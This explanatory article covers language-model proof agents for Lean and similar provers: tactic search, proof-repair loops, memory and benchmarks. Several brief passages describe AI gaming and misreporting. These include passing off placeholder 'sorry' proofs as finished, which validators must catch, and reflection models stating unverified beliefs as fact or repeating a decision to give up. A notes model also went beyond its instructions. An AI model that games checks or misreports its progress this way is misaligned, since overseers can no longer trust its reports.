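# Proof agents: how language models search for proofs with feedback from interactive provers

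## What are interactive provers, tactics and proof agents?

An interactive prover, or proof assistant, is a program that checks every step of proofs written in a formal language, along with the definitions and theorems they rely on. The relevant ones here are Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle. Mathematicians use them to check whether long arguments are correct, and engineers use them to show that software meets its specification. The drawback has always been the labour of writing the proofs. *Baldur* (First and Ringer, 2023) gives the example of CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq with a proof more than three times as long as the compiler's own code.

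A proof agent is a language model that writes a proof itself over many turns, using tools and the prover's responses. The model and the prover work well together because a language model can write a wrong proof that reads well, and the prover will reject it using little computing time. The model can therefore fail thousands of times without anyone having to read the failed proofs.

### A four-line proof

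Here is a Lean proof that "p and q" implies "q and p".

```lean
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

The top line is the statement. The parentheses introduce two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The claim starts after the colon that follows them, and everything after `:=` is the proof. The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies".

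The four indented lines are tactics. A tactic is a command that closes the current goal or turns it into simpler goals. A goal is something still to prove, together with the assumptions available for proving it. The Lean language reference defines the proof state as the ordered list of open goals. Most tactics act only on the first goal in that list. The *Tactics* chapter of the Rocq prover's manual likewise describes tactics as ways to transform the proof state. In the table below, assumptions are to the left of the ⊢ sign and the thing to prove is to its right.

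| Proof so far | Open goals |
|---|---|
| statement only | `⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |
| after `intro h` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p` |
| after `constructor` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q` and `h : p ∧ q ⊢ p` |
| after `exact h.2` | `h : p ∧ q ⊢ p` |
| after `exact h.1` | none |

The tactic `intro h` moves the "if" part of the claim into the assumptions and names it h. Proving an "and" means proving both halves, so `constructor` splits the goal in two. The expression `h.2` is the second half of h, a proof of q, and `exact` uses it to close the top goal. Order matters. If `exact h.1` came third, Lean would stop and report a type mismatch, because `h.1` proves p and the top goal is q.

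Tactics are ordinary programs, some of them large, and they can have bugs. Lean guards against these bugs by having tactics produce a proof term, a complete formal object that a separate program can check. For this theorem the term is `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`, a function that takes a proof of "p and q" and returns its halves in the opposite order. The kernel, the small core of the prover, checks only this term, not how it was produced. A faulty tactic can therefore confuse its user, but it cannot make a sound kernel accept a false theorem. For the same reason, users don't have to trust the language model that chose the tactics.

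The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the formal statement says what its author meant. A formal statement that does not is called a misformalisation. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, tell mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements because readers must check the meaning of the assumptions and conclusion themselves.

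Lean also lets an author leave gaps in a proof. If the last line of the proof above were `sorry` instead of `exact h.1`, the file would still compile, with a warning that the declaration uses `sorry`. Rocq's counterpart to this placeholder is `Admitted`. A formal proof that compiles but still contains placeholders is called a proof sketch. Sketches let a person or a model test the outline of an argument before filling in the parts. Placeholders are also an obvious way to cheat, so a separate program, the validator, has to reject them in a finished proof.

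Swapping p and q needs no earlier results. Most theorems do, and in Lean they come mainly from Mathlib, the shared library of formalised mathematics, which has more than 1.5 million lines. *From Chatbot to Proof Agent*, a summer-school lecture (Stoskopf, 2026), gives a small example: if a² + b² = 2 for real numbers a and b, then ab ≤ 1. The whole Lean proof is `nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]`. The tactic `nlinarith` searches automatically for proofs of inequalities, and the brackets give it a hint. `sq_nonneg` is the library's name for the fact that squares are never negative. Applied to a − b, that fact gives 2ab ≤ a² + b² = 2, so ab ≤ 1. To write this line, a model needs both the mathematical idea in the hint and the exact name of a lemma in a very large library. The second requirement causes a good deal of trouble. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and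 colleagues (2026) traced the largest sources of error in their agent's proofs to Mathlib theorems and tactics that the model had misremembered or misused.

### Three ways of using a language model

In tactic chaining, a program shows the model the current proof state and the model proposes one tactic. Given `⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, it might propose `intro h`. The prover runs that tactic, and the program sends the new state back to the model for the next proposal. Many proposals fail or don't lead to a proof, so the program normally keeps several candidates at each state and searches the resulting tree. The model always receives the exact current state, but the program has to call it at every step. First and Ringer point to the engineering difficulty this creates, since large models run on graphics chips and provers on ordinary processors, and the two have to exchange messages throughout the search.

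In whole-proof generation, the model receives the theorem and writes the entire proof before the prover runs any of it. First and Ringer trained a model on Isabelle proofs to do this. They typically sampled 16 or 64 candidate proofs for each theorem and counted the theorem as proved if Isabelle accepted any of them. One of their examples concerns a function that respects addition, applied to a sum over a set. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately, using induction for the finite case. The model's proof was two lines long and used a special induction rule that covers both cases. Generating whole proofs is simple and easy to run in parallel, but the model has to guess what goals will remain after each tactic, and one wrong lemma name makes an otherwise correct proof fail.

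A proof agent can use feedback from a failed attempt to try again. Its language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, as Stoskopf stresses, and receives only what the surrounding program, called the harness, sends. The harness stores the files and a record of earlier failures, runs the tools, tracks the budget and determines when to stop. Harnesses differ a lot in what they let the model do. In the harness described in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), the model makes small edits to a Lean file, which the harness compiles after each edit. Between edits, the model can search Mathlib or test a fragment of proof separately. AxProverBase, the agent built by Requena and colleagues, follows a more rigid cycle. In each round it runs one set of searches, writes a complete proof, gets the prover's verdict and records notes for the next round. This is whole-proof generation inside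 a loop, so the boundary between the categories is not sharp.

Any of these methods can use either a trained prover, which is a language model trained specifically to write formal proofs, or a general-purpose model that also answers questions and writes software.

### What the prover returns

The simplest feedback is an error message. When First and Ringer's model tried an induction on a set without first separating the finite and infinite cases, Isabelle returned the error "unable to figure out induct rule" with the line number. First and Ringer passed the theorem, the failed proof and this message to a second model, which they had trained to repair proofs using only those three inputs. Errors can also come from bad syntax, an object of the wrong type, a tactic that cannot make progress, or a computation that exceeds its time limit. A timeout is the least informative error because the step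 may be either wrong or slow.

Prover feedback also includes the remaining goals. When a tactic succeeds, the prover returns the goals it leaves. The prover also reports the goal at each placeholder in a proof sketch, so an agent can write an outline with `sorry` in place of the missing proofs and see what it still has to prove. The last kind of feedback is acceptance, which means no goals remain and the kernel has checked the proof term.

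The prover's feedback doesn't measure how close a proof is to completion. An error may come from a misspelt lemma name or a hopeless strategy, and a step that the prover accepts can still make the goal impossible to prove. The Lean tutorial gives an example in which the goal is 2 + 3 = 5. The tactic `generalize` can replace the 3 with an arbitrary number x, and Lean reports no error, but the new goal is 2 + x = 5, which can't be proved.

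### Counting attempts

Researchers usually report success as pass@k, the share of theorems that an agent proves in at least one of k independent attempts. Each attempt starts from scratch and uses no information from the others.

Suppose a system makes three attempts at each of four theorems. It proves theorem A on all three attempts, B and C on one attempt each, and D on none. For these same 12 attempts, pass@3 is 75%, because the system proved three of the four theorems at least once, while the average pass@1 is 42%, because 5 of the 12 attempts succeeded.

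How much repetition helps depends on the theorem. If each attempt has a chance s of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Eight attempts raise a 10% chance to 57%, but a 0.1% chance to only 0.8%. When Requena and colleagues sampled proofs from a model without feedback, repetition helped on the easier theorems but hardly ever produced a proof of the hardest ones.

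The bigger problem with pass@k is that it doesn't define an attempt. For First and Ringer's generator, an attempt is one proof that the model writes once. In GPT-f, an early tactic-chaining system, an attempt is a search that visits up to 128 goals and proposes 32 tactics at each, or up to 4,096 in total. Requena and colleagues count only runs in k, not the iterations within a run, so a result they report as pass@1 may involve 50 iterations of revising a proof. Moalla and colleagues compare this with Goedel-Architect, a system that plans a proof as a network of lemmas and may revise the plan up to 16 times, and whose results are also reported as pass@1. In Moalla and colleagues' own experiments, a single successful attempt took as many as 1,123 rounds of work, and the longest took 95 hours.

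Counting tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, does not fully fix this either, because a token that the model writes can cost up to a hundred times as much as one that it rereads from a cache. Moalla and colleagues therefore compare systems by dollars per problem. This is a rough measure of computation but a much better one than the number of attempts, so a pass@1 figure is not very informative without a budget.

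### The benchmarks

A benchmark in this field is a set of formal statements without their proofs. These seven recur in the literature:

- miniF2F has 488 problems from high-school competitions, up to the International Mathematical Olympiad, in versions for several provers.
- PutnamBench takes its problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, with 672 in Lean, 640 in Isabelle and 412 in Rocq.
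- FATE covers abstract and commutative algebra at three levels, from textbook exercises (FATE-M) through FATE-H to problems at or beyond the level of PhD qualifying exams (FATE-X).
- *Formal Conjectures* (2026) is a growing Lean collection of research-level statements, some of them open problems, with frozen subsets for fair comparison.
- *FormalQualBench* consists of 23 Lean theorems at the level of PhD qualifying exams, each with the definitions needed to state it.
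- AutoformBench, by Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *AutoformBench*, has 341 Lean tasks from 24 advanced mathematical sources, where the agent gets the informal proof but must build missing definitions and lemmas itself.
- CoqStoq gathers theorems from open-source Rocq projects, many of them about software.

### From GPT-f to general-purpose models

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, an OpenAI prover that worked in Metamath. Metamath is a very simple formal system in which every step substitutes terms into an earlier theorem so that its conclusion matches the goal. Proving 3 + 2 = 5 this way requires the intermediate expression 4 + 1, which does not appear in the goal, so the prover has to come up with it. Polu and Sutskever thought a language model could generate such terms, which older automated provers struggled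 to do. GPT-f found some proofs shorter than the existing ones, and the Metamath community accepted them into its main library.

The components of later agents appeared in 2023. LeanDojo let programs operate Lean and fetch relevant library lemmas for the model, First and Ringer had the model write whole proofs and repair failed ones, and COPRA ran a general-purpose model in an early harness. In July 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, together with a separate geometry system, reached silver-medal standard on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the computation took up to three days per problem.

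Few formal proofs existed for models to learn from, which limited trained provers. DeepSeek-Prover (2024) and Goedel-Prover (2025) addressed this by turning informal problems into formal statements in bulk, having the model try to prove them, and training it on the proofs the kernel accepted. Goedel-Prover's collection had 1.64 million statements, more than 800,000 of them with proofs. In Hilbert (2025), a general-purpose model planned the argument and broke it into lemmas, and a trained prover wrote the Lean code.

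By 2026 many systems used general-purpose language models instead of models trained specially to write proofs. Requena and colleagues recall that a few years earlier, general-purpose models wrote Lean so poorly that special training was often necessary. Newer ones have closed much of that gap, and they are less affected than specially trained models, which can fall out of date, when new versions of Lean and Mathlib come out. Requena and colleagues' agent, from February 2026, and Moalla and colleagues' h1, from October 2026, both put a general-purpose model in a simple loop with the interactive prover. h1 works on one file at a time. Moalla and colleagues note that a project on the scale of Anthropic's 2026 formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem takes many agents working in parallel across many files.

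## How does tactic-by-tactic search work, and where does it fail?

In tactic chaining, the model only proposes tactics, and a search program chooses which proof state to work on next. Systems differ mainly in how they make that choice.

### The search loop

The search program builds a tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) describes the loop that GPT-f introduced. The program takes the highest-scoring state it has not yet worked on and has the model sample several tactics for it. The prover runs each one, and the program adds the new states to the tree. It repeats this until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. *BFS-Prover* (Xin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible outcomes for a tactic: it finishes the proof, produces a valid new state that joins the queue, or causes an error that ends the branch.

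For the earlier goal `⊢ p ∧ q → q ∧ p`, the model might propose `intro h`, `constructor` and `exact h.1`. Lean rejects `constructor` because the goal is not yet an "and", and `exact h.1` because `h` does not exist yet. Only `intro h` gives a new state, `h : p ∧ q ⊢ q ∧ p`. From there, the model might propose `constructor`, `exact h` and `clear h`. Lean rejects `exact h` because `h` proves "p and q" and the goal is "q and p". It accepts `constructor`, which leads to the four-line proof. It also accepts `clear h`, which deletes the assumption and leaves an unprovable goal. Both new states join the queue, so the program needs a score to choose between them.

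Most proposed tactics never enter the search queue. Sadi's master's thesis, *Analysis of artificial neural networks for solving reasoning tasks* (2026), tested three trained provers on the same 1,000 Mathlib theorems. One of them, InternLM2.5-StepProver, produced 65,999 tactics, of which 56,254 were well-formed Lean but only 9,661 advanced a proof. Across the three models, 75–83% of well-formed tactics failed. Failures take little time, though. *REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports median running times of 12 to 43 milliseconds per tactic, depending on how far the model had been trained.

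### Best-first search

GPT-f's standard score uses the model's own probabilities. The model gives each tactic a probability, and the score of a state is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities along the path to it. This ranks states in the same order as multiplying the probabilities would. The trouble is that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the score can only fall as a path gets longer. The search therefore tends to favour short, shallow attempts. Xin and colleagues' system, BFS-Prover, corrects for length:

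score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L^α

Here L is the number of tactics on the path, p₁ to p_L are their probabilities, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. The score is the plain sum when α = 0 and the average when α = 1. The table compares a state reached by one unlikely tactic with a state reached by four fairly likely tactics. The program works on the state with the higher score first.

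| α | One tactic with probability 0.3 | Four tactics with probability 0.7 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.20 | −1.43 |
| 0.5 | −1.20 | −0.71 |
| 1 | −1.20 | −0.36 |

The plain sum puts the shorter path first, and either correction reverses the order. Xin and colleagues used α = 0.5 in their main test, with two tactics per expansion and up to 600 expansions per search. With 2,048 searches per theorem, their 7-billion-parameter model proved 70.8% of the 244 miniF2F test problems. Adding searches with α = 0 and α = 1 raised the total to 72.95%. Some of that gain may come from running more searches, and Xin and colleagues report no test that isolates the effect of the length correction.

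### Monte Carlo tree search

A tactic that the model is likely to write may still not lead to a proof. Monte Carlo tree search therefore adds a learned value function, which estimates how promising a state is, and updates these estimates during the search. Polu and Sutskever had already trained a value function for GPT-f. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, built a search that was based on a value function and modelled on AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go.

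Their search repeats three steps. First comes selection. Starting from the theorem, the program picks a tactic at each goal until it reaches goals it has not yet expanded. On Lean it picks the tactic with the highest value of this formula, known as PUCT:

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found after using this tactic, and P is the probability the model gives the tactic. N counts all earlier selections at this goal, n counts the selections of this tactic, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and the program has made 16 selections at a goal. It chose tactic A 15 times, with P = 0.6 and Q = 0.2, and tactic B once, with P = 0.2 and Q = 0.3. A scores 0.2 + 0.6 × 4/16 = 0.35, and B scores 0.3 + 0.2 × 4/2 = 0.70, so the program tries B next. Best-first search has no such way to return to neglected tactics.

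The second step is expansion, in which the model proposes tactics for the selected goals and the prover runs them. The third is back-propagation, which carries the new information up the tree. A solved goal gets the value 1, and a goal where every tactic failed gets 0. For any other goal, the value is an estimate, made by a model called the critic, of the chance of finding a proof. When a tactic leaves several goals, all of them need proofs, so the program multiplies their values. Three goals with values 1, 0.5 and 0.1 give their parent a value of 0.05. Lample and colleagues say they treat the goals as independent for simplicity. But if two goals depend on the same obscure library lemma, the model will probably prove both or neither.

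In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) gave AlphaProof a reward of −1 for every tactic, so its value function instead estimates how many tactics remain. When a state splits into independent goals, only the longest branch counts, so goals that need 2, 3 and 10 more tactics count as 10, not 15. AlphaProof also samples more tactics at important states as the search continues, because possible tactics, unlike legal chess moves, are unlimited and the first batch may not contain a useful one.

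The evidence on how much the value estimate helps is mixed. When Lample and colleagues removed the critic, their system's success rate fell from 57.4% to 52.2% on Metamath test theorems and from 78.1% to 65.6% on a set of mathematical identities. With a critic trained to treat every unsolved goal as hopeless, the success rate on the identities was 63.1%, lower than with no critic. In Wang and colleagues' 2026 system, switching off the value estimate reduced the number of theorems proved only from 195 to 193 out of 244 and made the proofs slightly longer. But they switched it off only at test time, in a model that had already learned from searches guided by values, so this result may understate its contribution. BFS-Prover, which had no value estimate, outscored the earlier systems with critics that Xin and colleagues compared it with.

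### Long proofs

With eight candidate tactics per state, a search to depth 10 has 8¹⁰ possible chains, about 1.07 billion. If a program instead follows a single chain of 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

Both calculations overstate the difficulty of search, because the prover immediately prunes most of the billion chains. In Sadi's data, about 15% of the tactics that InternLM2.5-StepProver proposed advanced a proof, so eight proposals leave on average 1.2 new states. At that rate, there would be about five chains at depth 10. This is a crude average, and it also suggests that a search could run out of states altogether.

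The 8% figure assumes that the steps are independent and that the search never backtracks. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a theorem that resembles the training data may be easy throughout. Many theorems also have several proofs, so a step can differ from the expected one and still be right. Most importantly, a search can backtrack. If it tried two independent candidates at every step and needed only one of them to be right, the chance of completing 50 steps would rise to 88%. This estimate is optimistic because two proposals from the same model tend to contain the same mistakes, and because it assumes the search can identify the right candidate. That is easy when Lean returns an error, but hard when a tactic like `clear h` raises no error and leaves a state that has no proof. The search may then use much of its budget below that state.

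In *INT*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran an early experiment on the effect of proof length. They generated inequality theorems from a small set of axioms, so they knew how many steps each theorem's original proof took. They trained a small neural network only on theorems with three-step proofs, then tested it on theorems with longer proofs, with and without Monte Carlo tree search.

| Steps in the original proof | Without search | With search |
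|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 50% | 64% |
| 7 | 25% | 40% |

Compounding errors alone do not explain this drop. If each step had the same independent chance of success, a 92% success rate at three steps would fall to 87% at five and 82% at seven. The longer theorems were also unlike anything in training. A network that Wu and colleagues trained on seven-step proofs proved 58% of the seven-step theorems without search and 81% with it. These networks are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest, but search helped at every length.

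*Why Agentic Theorem Prover Works* (Sonoda, Akiyama and Uezato, 2026) also connects length to failure, through a theoretical result about a prover that always takes the tactic with the highest estimated chance of success and never goes back. Its success rate is lower than that of the best possible prover on the same budget by at most 2 × ε × the average number of steps per attempt, where ε bounds the error in the estimates. If ε is 0.01, the loss could be up to 40 percentage points when attempts average 20 steps, and up to 10 when they average five. The real loss may be far smaller. The bound grows with length because every step is another chance to choose badly, and one early mistake can lead to a dead end or a much longer route.

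Search can find long proofs under favourable conditions. Lample and colleagues' system proved a hyperbolic identity in 82 steps and a trigonometric one in 117. Without search, a prover that got each step right 95% of the time would complete a 117-step proof about once in 400 tries. But the system worked in a simple environment built for rewriting formulas, and it had trained on its own attempts at the same set of identities.

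### Plans, error messages and lemmas

The model sees the current proof state and, in some systems, the preceding steps, but it has no outline of the proof, so its next tactic may not continue the idea behind the last one. Best-first search can also jump from one partial proof to another, as Lample and colleagues point out. A person who abandons a proof by induction usually knows why it failed and what to try instead, whereas the search program just moves to another state in its queue. If the queue is empty, the search ends. In Sadi's test of InternLM2.5-StepProver, 324 of the 1,000 searches ended because no states remained, and 198 ran out of time. Sadi attributes running out of states to the model repeating similar tactics.

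Tactic search also makes little use of error messages. In the basic loop, the program discards each failed tactic along with its error message. Xin and colleagues used failures in training by pairing each successful tactic with one that had caused an error at the same state, then training the model to prefer the successful one. At 2,048 searches per theorem, this raised the success rate from 70.4% to 70.8%, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. The model still did not use the error messages during a search.

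Sadi gave a second model the proof state, the failed tactic and Lean's error message, and had it propose a replacement. It corrected 16.3% of errors, but the number of theorems proved rose only from 457 to 459, even with a longer time limit. This is probably because repairing one tactic doesn't help when the search is already going the wrong way. By contrast, the system in *OProver* (2026) passes the full error text to a model that rewrites the whole proof, so an error on the last line can lead to a change in the first.

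The third difficulty is introducing a useful lemma. Lean's `have` tactic lets a proof state an intermediate claim, prove it and then use it. A model could state any of infinitely many claims, and the right one may not be apparent from the goal. Hubert and colleagues give the example of a tactic that defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. This is a version of Euclid's step for showing that there is always a larger prime, and the model has to come up with n! + 1 itself. Best-first search will rank such a step low if the model assigns it a low probability. A value estimate can also be too low. In Lample and colleagues' scheme, the lemma is an extra goal, and its value, a number below one, is multiplied into the total. The step therefore looks worthwhile only if the critic's estimate for the main goal rises to reflect that the lemma has made it easier.

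Tactic search can still find routine lemmas. BFS-Prover proved an inequality from the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad by stating that three squares are non-negative and then combining those facts with `nlinarith`. Training can also lead a model to state such lemmas more often. Wang and colleagues compared versions of their model on 151 problems that every version solved. After reinforcement learning on proofs from its own searches, the model introduced more intermediate claims, and the average proof fell from 21.7 steps to 5.2. Proofs became shorter partly because the model had learned to put several operations into one step. The median tactic grew from 19 characters to 66 and took more than three times as long to run. The training objective rewarded this because it counted steps, not computing time.

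### What tactic search has achieved

AlphaProof's silver-medal result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the first medal-level performance by an AI system, is the strongest evidence for the method. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, for a total of four out of six (Google DeepMind, 2024).

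AlphaProof's medal result supports tactic search combined with a very large amount of training, more than it supports search alone. Hubert and colleagues generated about 80 million formal problems from roughly one million informal ones, and AlphaProof trained by trying to prove or disprove them. The main training phase took about 80,000 days of computing time on TPUs, Google's AI chips. Afterwards, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of a set of past Olympiad problems with just 300 search simulations each. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one TPU raised the share of Olympiad and Putnam problems solved by over 10 percentage points. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained on variants of each problem, which added another 15 points.

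Other systems also gain less and less from extra search. BFS-Prover solved 65.0% of miniF2F with 64 searches per theorem and 70.8% with 2,048. Wang and colleagues' model solved 188 of the 244 problems with 512 simulations per search and 195 with 8,192.

That model has only 1.7 billion parameters, but with search it proved 79.9% of the miniF2F test problems at pass@32. The full test took about three hours on 32 graphics chips, or 24 chip-minutes per problem. Kimina-Prover-RL, a whole-proof model of the same size, scored 76.6% at pass@32. Larger whole-proof models did better, with 86.1% for the 4-billion-parameter Pythagoras-Prover and 93.3% for the 32-billion-parameter OProver, which also revises its failed proofs. The models' budgets were not equal, since 32 attempts by Wang and colleagues' model allow up to 262,144 search simulations per theorem.

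## How does an agent revise a whole proof from the prover's feedback?

Basic tactic search discards error messages. A refinement loop sends them back to the model with the failed proof, and the model can then revise any part of that proof, including the overall approach.

AxProverBase and h1 both work this way. They differ mainly in how long the model works before it loses its conversation and has to continue from notes. AxProverBase starts a new conversation after every complete proof. h1 lets the model take many turns first, where a turn is one response from the model plus the tools it calls.

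### One round of the loop

A round in h1 starts with a Lean file that imports all of Mathlib and contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. To edit the file, the model gives a piece of existing text and its replacement, so it can correct one line of a 500-line proof without rewriting the rest. AxProverBase has no edit command, so its model writes out the whole theorem and proof every time.

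h1 compiles the file after every edit, whether or not the model asks for it. Lean returns its errors with their positions, and the open goal at each remaining `sorry`. The model can undo its last edit, and if an edit makes Lean crash or run out of time, h1 restores the previous version of the file. AxProverBase compiles only once per round, so its model has to spend a whole round to see the open goals in a proof sketch.

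h1's model has three tools for finding library results. LeanExplore takes a description in ordinary language, Loogle takes a name or a pattern, and grep finds exact text in Mathlib's source. To find `sq_nonneg` without its name, the model could describe the fact to LeanExplore or give Loogle the pattern `0 ≤ _ ^ 2`. AxProverBase offers a natural-language search of Mathlib and a web search, but the model gets only one batch of searches per round, before it writes the proof. If the results are poor, it can't try different wording until the next round.

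h1's model can also test fragments. It sends a few lines of Lean to a REPL, a program that runs code and returns the result, without touching the working file. This is a cheap way to find out whether a tactic closes a particular inequality, or whether the theorem holds for small numbers. A separate tool, Lean's language server, shows the goal at any line or the definition of any term. AxProverBase has neither.

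The model submits the file when it considers the proof complete, and h1 forces a submission at the turn limit. The validator, SafeVerify, then checks the proof against the original statement. AxProverBase uses a program to look for placeholders, added axioms and tactics such as `apply?` that only suggest a proof. A second language model then checks that the statement is unchanged and looks for other tricks.

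If the proof fails, another call to a language model writes notes for the next round. In h1, this reflection step normally reads the round's transcript and the validator's output, and the next round starts with the original statement, the current file, the validator's output and the notes. AxProverBase gives its model the full previous attempt and the notes. The loop continues until a proof passes or the budget runs out. The budget is 50 rounds in the main AxProverBase tests and a dollar limit in h1.

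### A proof that took two rounds

Requena and colleagues published the complete record of AxProverBase proving problem 116 of FATE-M, which they chose because it is easy to follow. The problem is to prove that if two elements a and b of a ring satisfy ab = −ba, then (a + b)² and (a − b)² both equal a² + b². A ring is a structure with addition, subtraction and multiplication in which ab and ba may differ. On paper the proof takes one line. Expanding (a + b)² gives a² + ab + ba + b², and the middle terms cancel. The other square works the same way.

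The model found this argument immediately. Its two searches of Mathlib returned twelve results, most of them about power series and polynomials. The closest match was the formula (a + b)(a + b) = aa + 2ab + bb, which doesn't help here because it requires ab = ba. The model then wrote a proof that first states ab + ba = 0 as a helper fact, `hab`, and proves it with the tactic `ring`. For each square, the proof expands the expression with the related tactic `ring_nf` and then tries to replace ab + ba with zero.

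Lean returned three errors. In the proof of `hab`, it reported that `ring_nf`, which `ring` falls back on, had made no progress. In both halves of the main proof, it could not find ab + ba in the goal, because the squares were still unexpanded. All three errors occurred because `ring` and `ring_nf` rely on multiplication being commutative. Lean's messages didn't mention commutativity, so the model had to infer this from the goals and from the assumption that R is a general ring.

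The model that wrote the notes did record that the two tactics fail in non-commutative rings and that the squares need expanding by hand, and it listed lemmas for doing so, including `pow_two`, `add_mul` and `mul_add`. The notes were useful, but one was headed "Correct approach" even though Requena and colleagues had asked for only facts, not proposed strategies. Another called `hab` correct without mentioning that Lean had rejected its proof.

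In the second round, the searches again found little of use, returning results about binary numbers and lemmas internal to the `ring` tactic. The lemmas for expanding the squares were already in the notes, and the model came up with the other names itself. It repaired the proof of `hab` with a lemma about adding a number to its negative, then handled (a + b)² as follows.

| Tactic | What is left to prove |
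|---|---|
| none yet | (a + b)² = a² + b² |
| `rw [sq (a + b), sq a, sq b]` | (a + b)(a + b) = aa + bb |
| `rw [add_mul, mul_add, mul_add]` | aa + ab + (ba + bb) = aa + bb |
| `rw [add_assoc, ← add_assoc (a * b), hab, zero_add]` | nothing |

The tactic `rw` rewrites the goal using the equations in brackets. The last line moves the parentheses so that ab and ba are grouped together, replaces their sum with zero and removes the zero. The proof for (a − b)² is longer because the model first had to turn subtractions into additions of negatives. This time the file compiled, and the reviewing model approved it.

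The model's planning for this proof left open whether Lean had a tactic called `noncomm_ring`. Mathlib does have this tactic, which is meant for expanding expressions in non-commutative rings. But AxProverBase's model couldn't try it without using a whole round, so it moved the parentheses by hand. In h1, the model could have tested the tactic in the REPL within the same round.

### What the agent remembers

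Requena and colleagues describe three forms of memory. With no memory, the model sees only the theorem in each round, so the loop is equivalent to sampling k independent proofs. With a history, the model also sees its most recent attempts, including its reasoning, the code and Lean's feedback. A history of one attempt is enough to repair the latest errors, but the model may later repeat a mistake from an attempt it no longer sees. A history of five attempts makes this less likely, but it lengthens every prompt and still leaves out older attempts.

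The third form is notes the agent keeps for itself, as in the example above. After every round, the agent rewrites these short notes to add what it has just learned and keep the important earlier lessons, so a lesson from the second round can still be there in the fortieth. With notes, AxProverBase proved about 7% more theorems than with a history of five attempts, and its total cost was 20% lower, or 10% lower over the same number of rounds. Its results also varied half as much between runs, though this figure is rough because Requena and colleagues ran each version only twice.

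A mistake in the notes can mislead every later round, since the model has no other record to check them against. Moalla and colleagues saw this happen in h1, where the reflection model sometimes stated an unverified belief as fact or repeated an earlier decision to give up. They now tell it to attribute every mathematical belief to the earlier attempt ("You concluded..."), and to state as fact only the contents of the file and what Lean or the validator reported. It must also leave out any claim that the problem is open or too hard.

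These rules are part of a set of detailed prompts that Moalla and colleagues tested on six open problems posed by Paul Erdős. With the same limit of $150 per attempt, one attempt with the detailed prompts did better than six attempts with one-line prompts. The detailed prompts also explain the tools and encourage persistence, so the result is only weak evidence for the rules about notes.

The reflection model doesn't seem to need a full transcript. When h1 gave it only the final attempt, the validator's feedback and the previous notes, h1 solved 67 problems instead of 69 on one benchmark and 64 instead of 63 on another. This made reflection cheaper, but the proving model then needed 12–18% more calls, and the total cost hardly changed.

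How much memory matters also depends on the model. When a conversation nears the longest text the model can handle, Arnal and colleagues' harness for AutoformBench replaces it with a summary and keeps the files. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, had solved 79 of the 341 tasks before its first summary and 180 by the end. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 176 to 201. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, solved 281 without needing a summary.

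### Feedback, memory and search

Requena and colleagues added AxProverBase's components one at a time to measure what each contributes. They used 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems and Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, with up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning per response. Without feedback, 20 independent attempts per problem solved only about 5% of them. Showing the model its previous attempt and Lean's errors gave the largest gain, followed by longer memory and then search tools.

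The errors help explain why. Requena and colleagues classified the first error in every failed proof. The full system, with notes and search, had 53% fewer errors from non-existent names and 26% fewer syntax errors than the version with feedback alone. Failures from unsolved goals barely changed, rising by 3%, so their share of all failures grew from 27% to 36%. Lean usually reports unsolved goals only when the syntax and names are right, so the agent was spending more of its rounds on mathematics and fewer on fixing syntax and names.

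Arnal and colleagues removed the feedback loop entirely. On the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single gap to fill, they gave each model the statement, the surrounding definitions and the informal proof, and allowed it one attempt at writing the Lean proof. GPT-5.6 Sol solved six tasks (2.6%) this way, compared with 163 (70.9%) as an agent. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash solved three (1.3%) in one attempt and 148 (64.3%) as an agent.

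That comparison changes several things at once, because the agent had tools, feedback, many turns and up to $200 to spend per task. So Arnal and colleagues also removed individual tools on a fixed set of 72 tasks, keeping the loop and the budget the same. In the table below, "build" means compiling the whole project.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
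| No REPL | 45 | 36 |
| No Loogle | 44 | 35 |
| No build | 39 | 24 |
| No REPL or build | 4 | 1 |
| File tools only | 1 | 1 |

The REPL and the build tool can largely replace each other, because both run Lean. With neither, GPT-5.6 Sol could still reason, edit files and search Mathlib over many turns, but it solved only four tasks. The model therefore needs to run Lean, and extra time to think can't explain most of the agent's advantage. Each reduced version had only one run, so differences of one or two tasks mean little, but the drop to four is too large to be chance.

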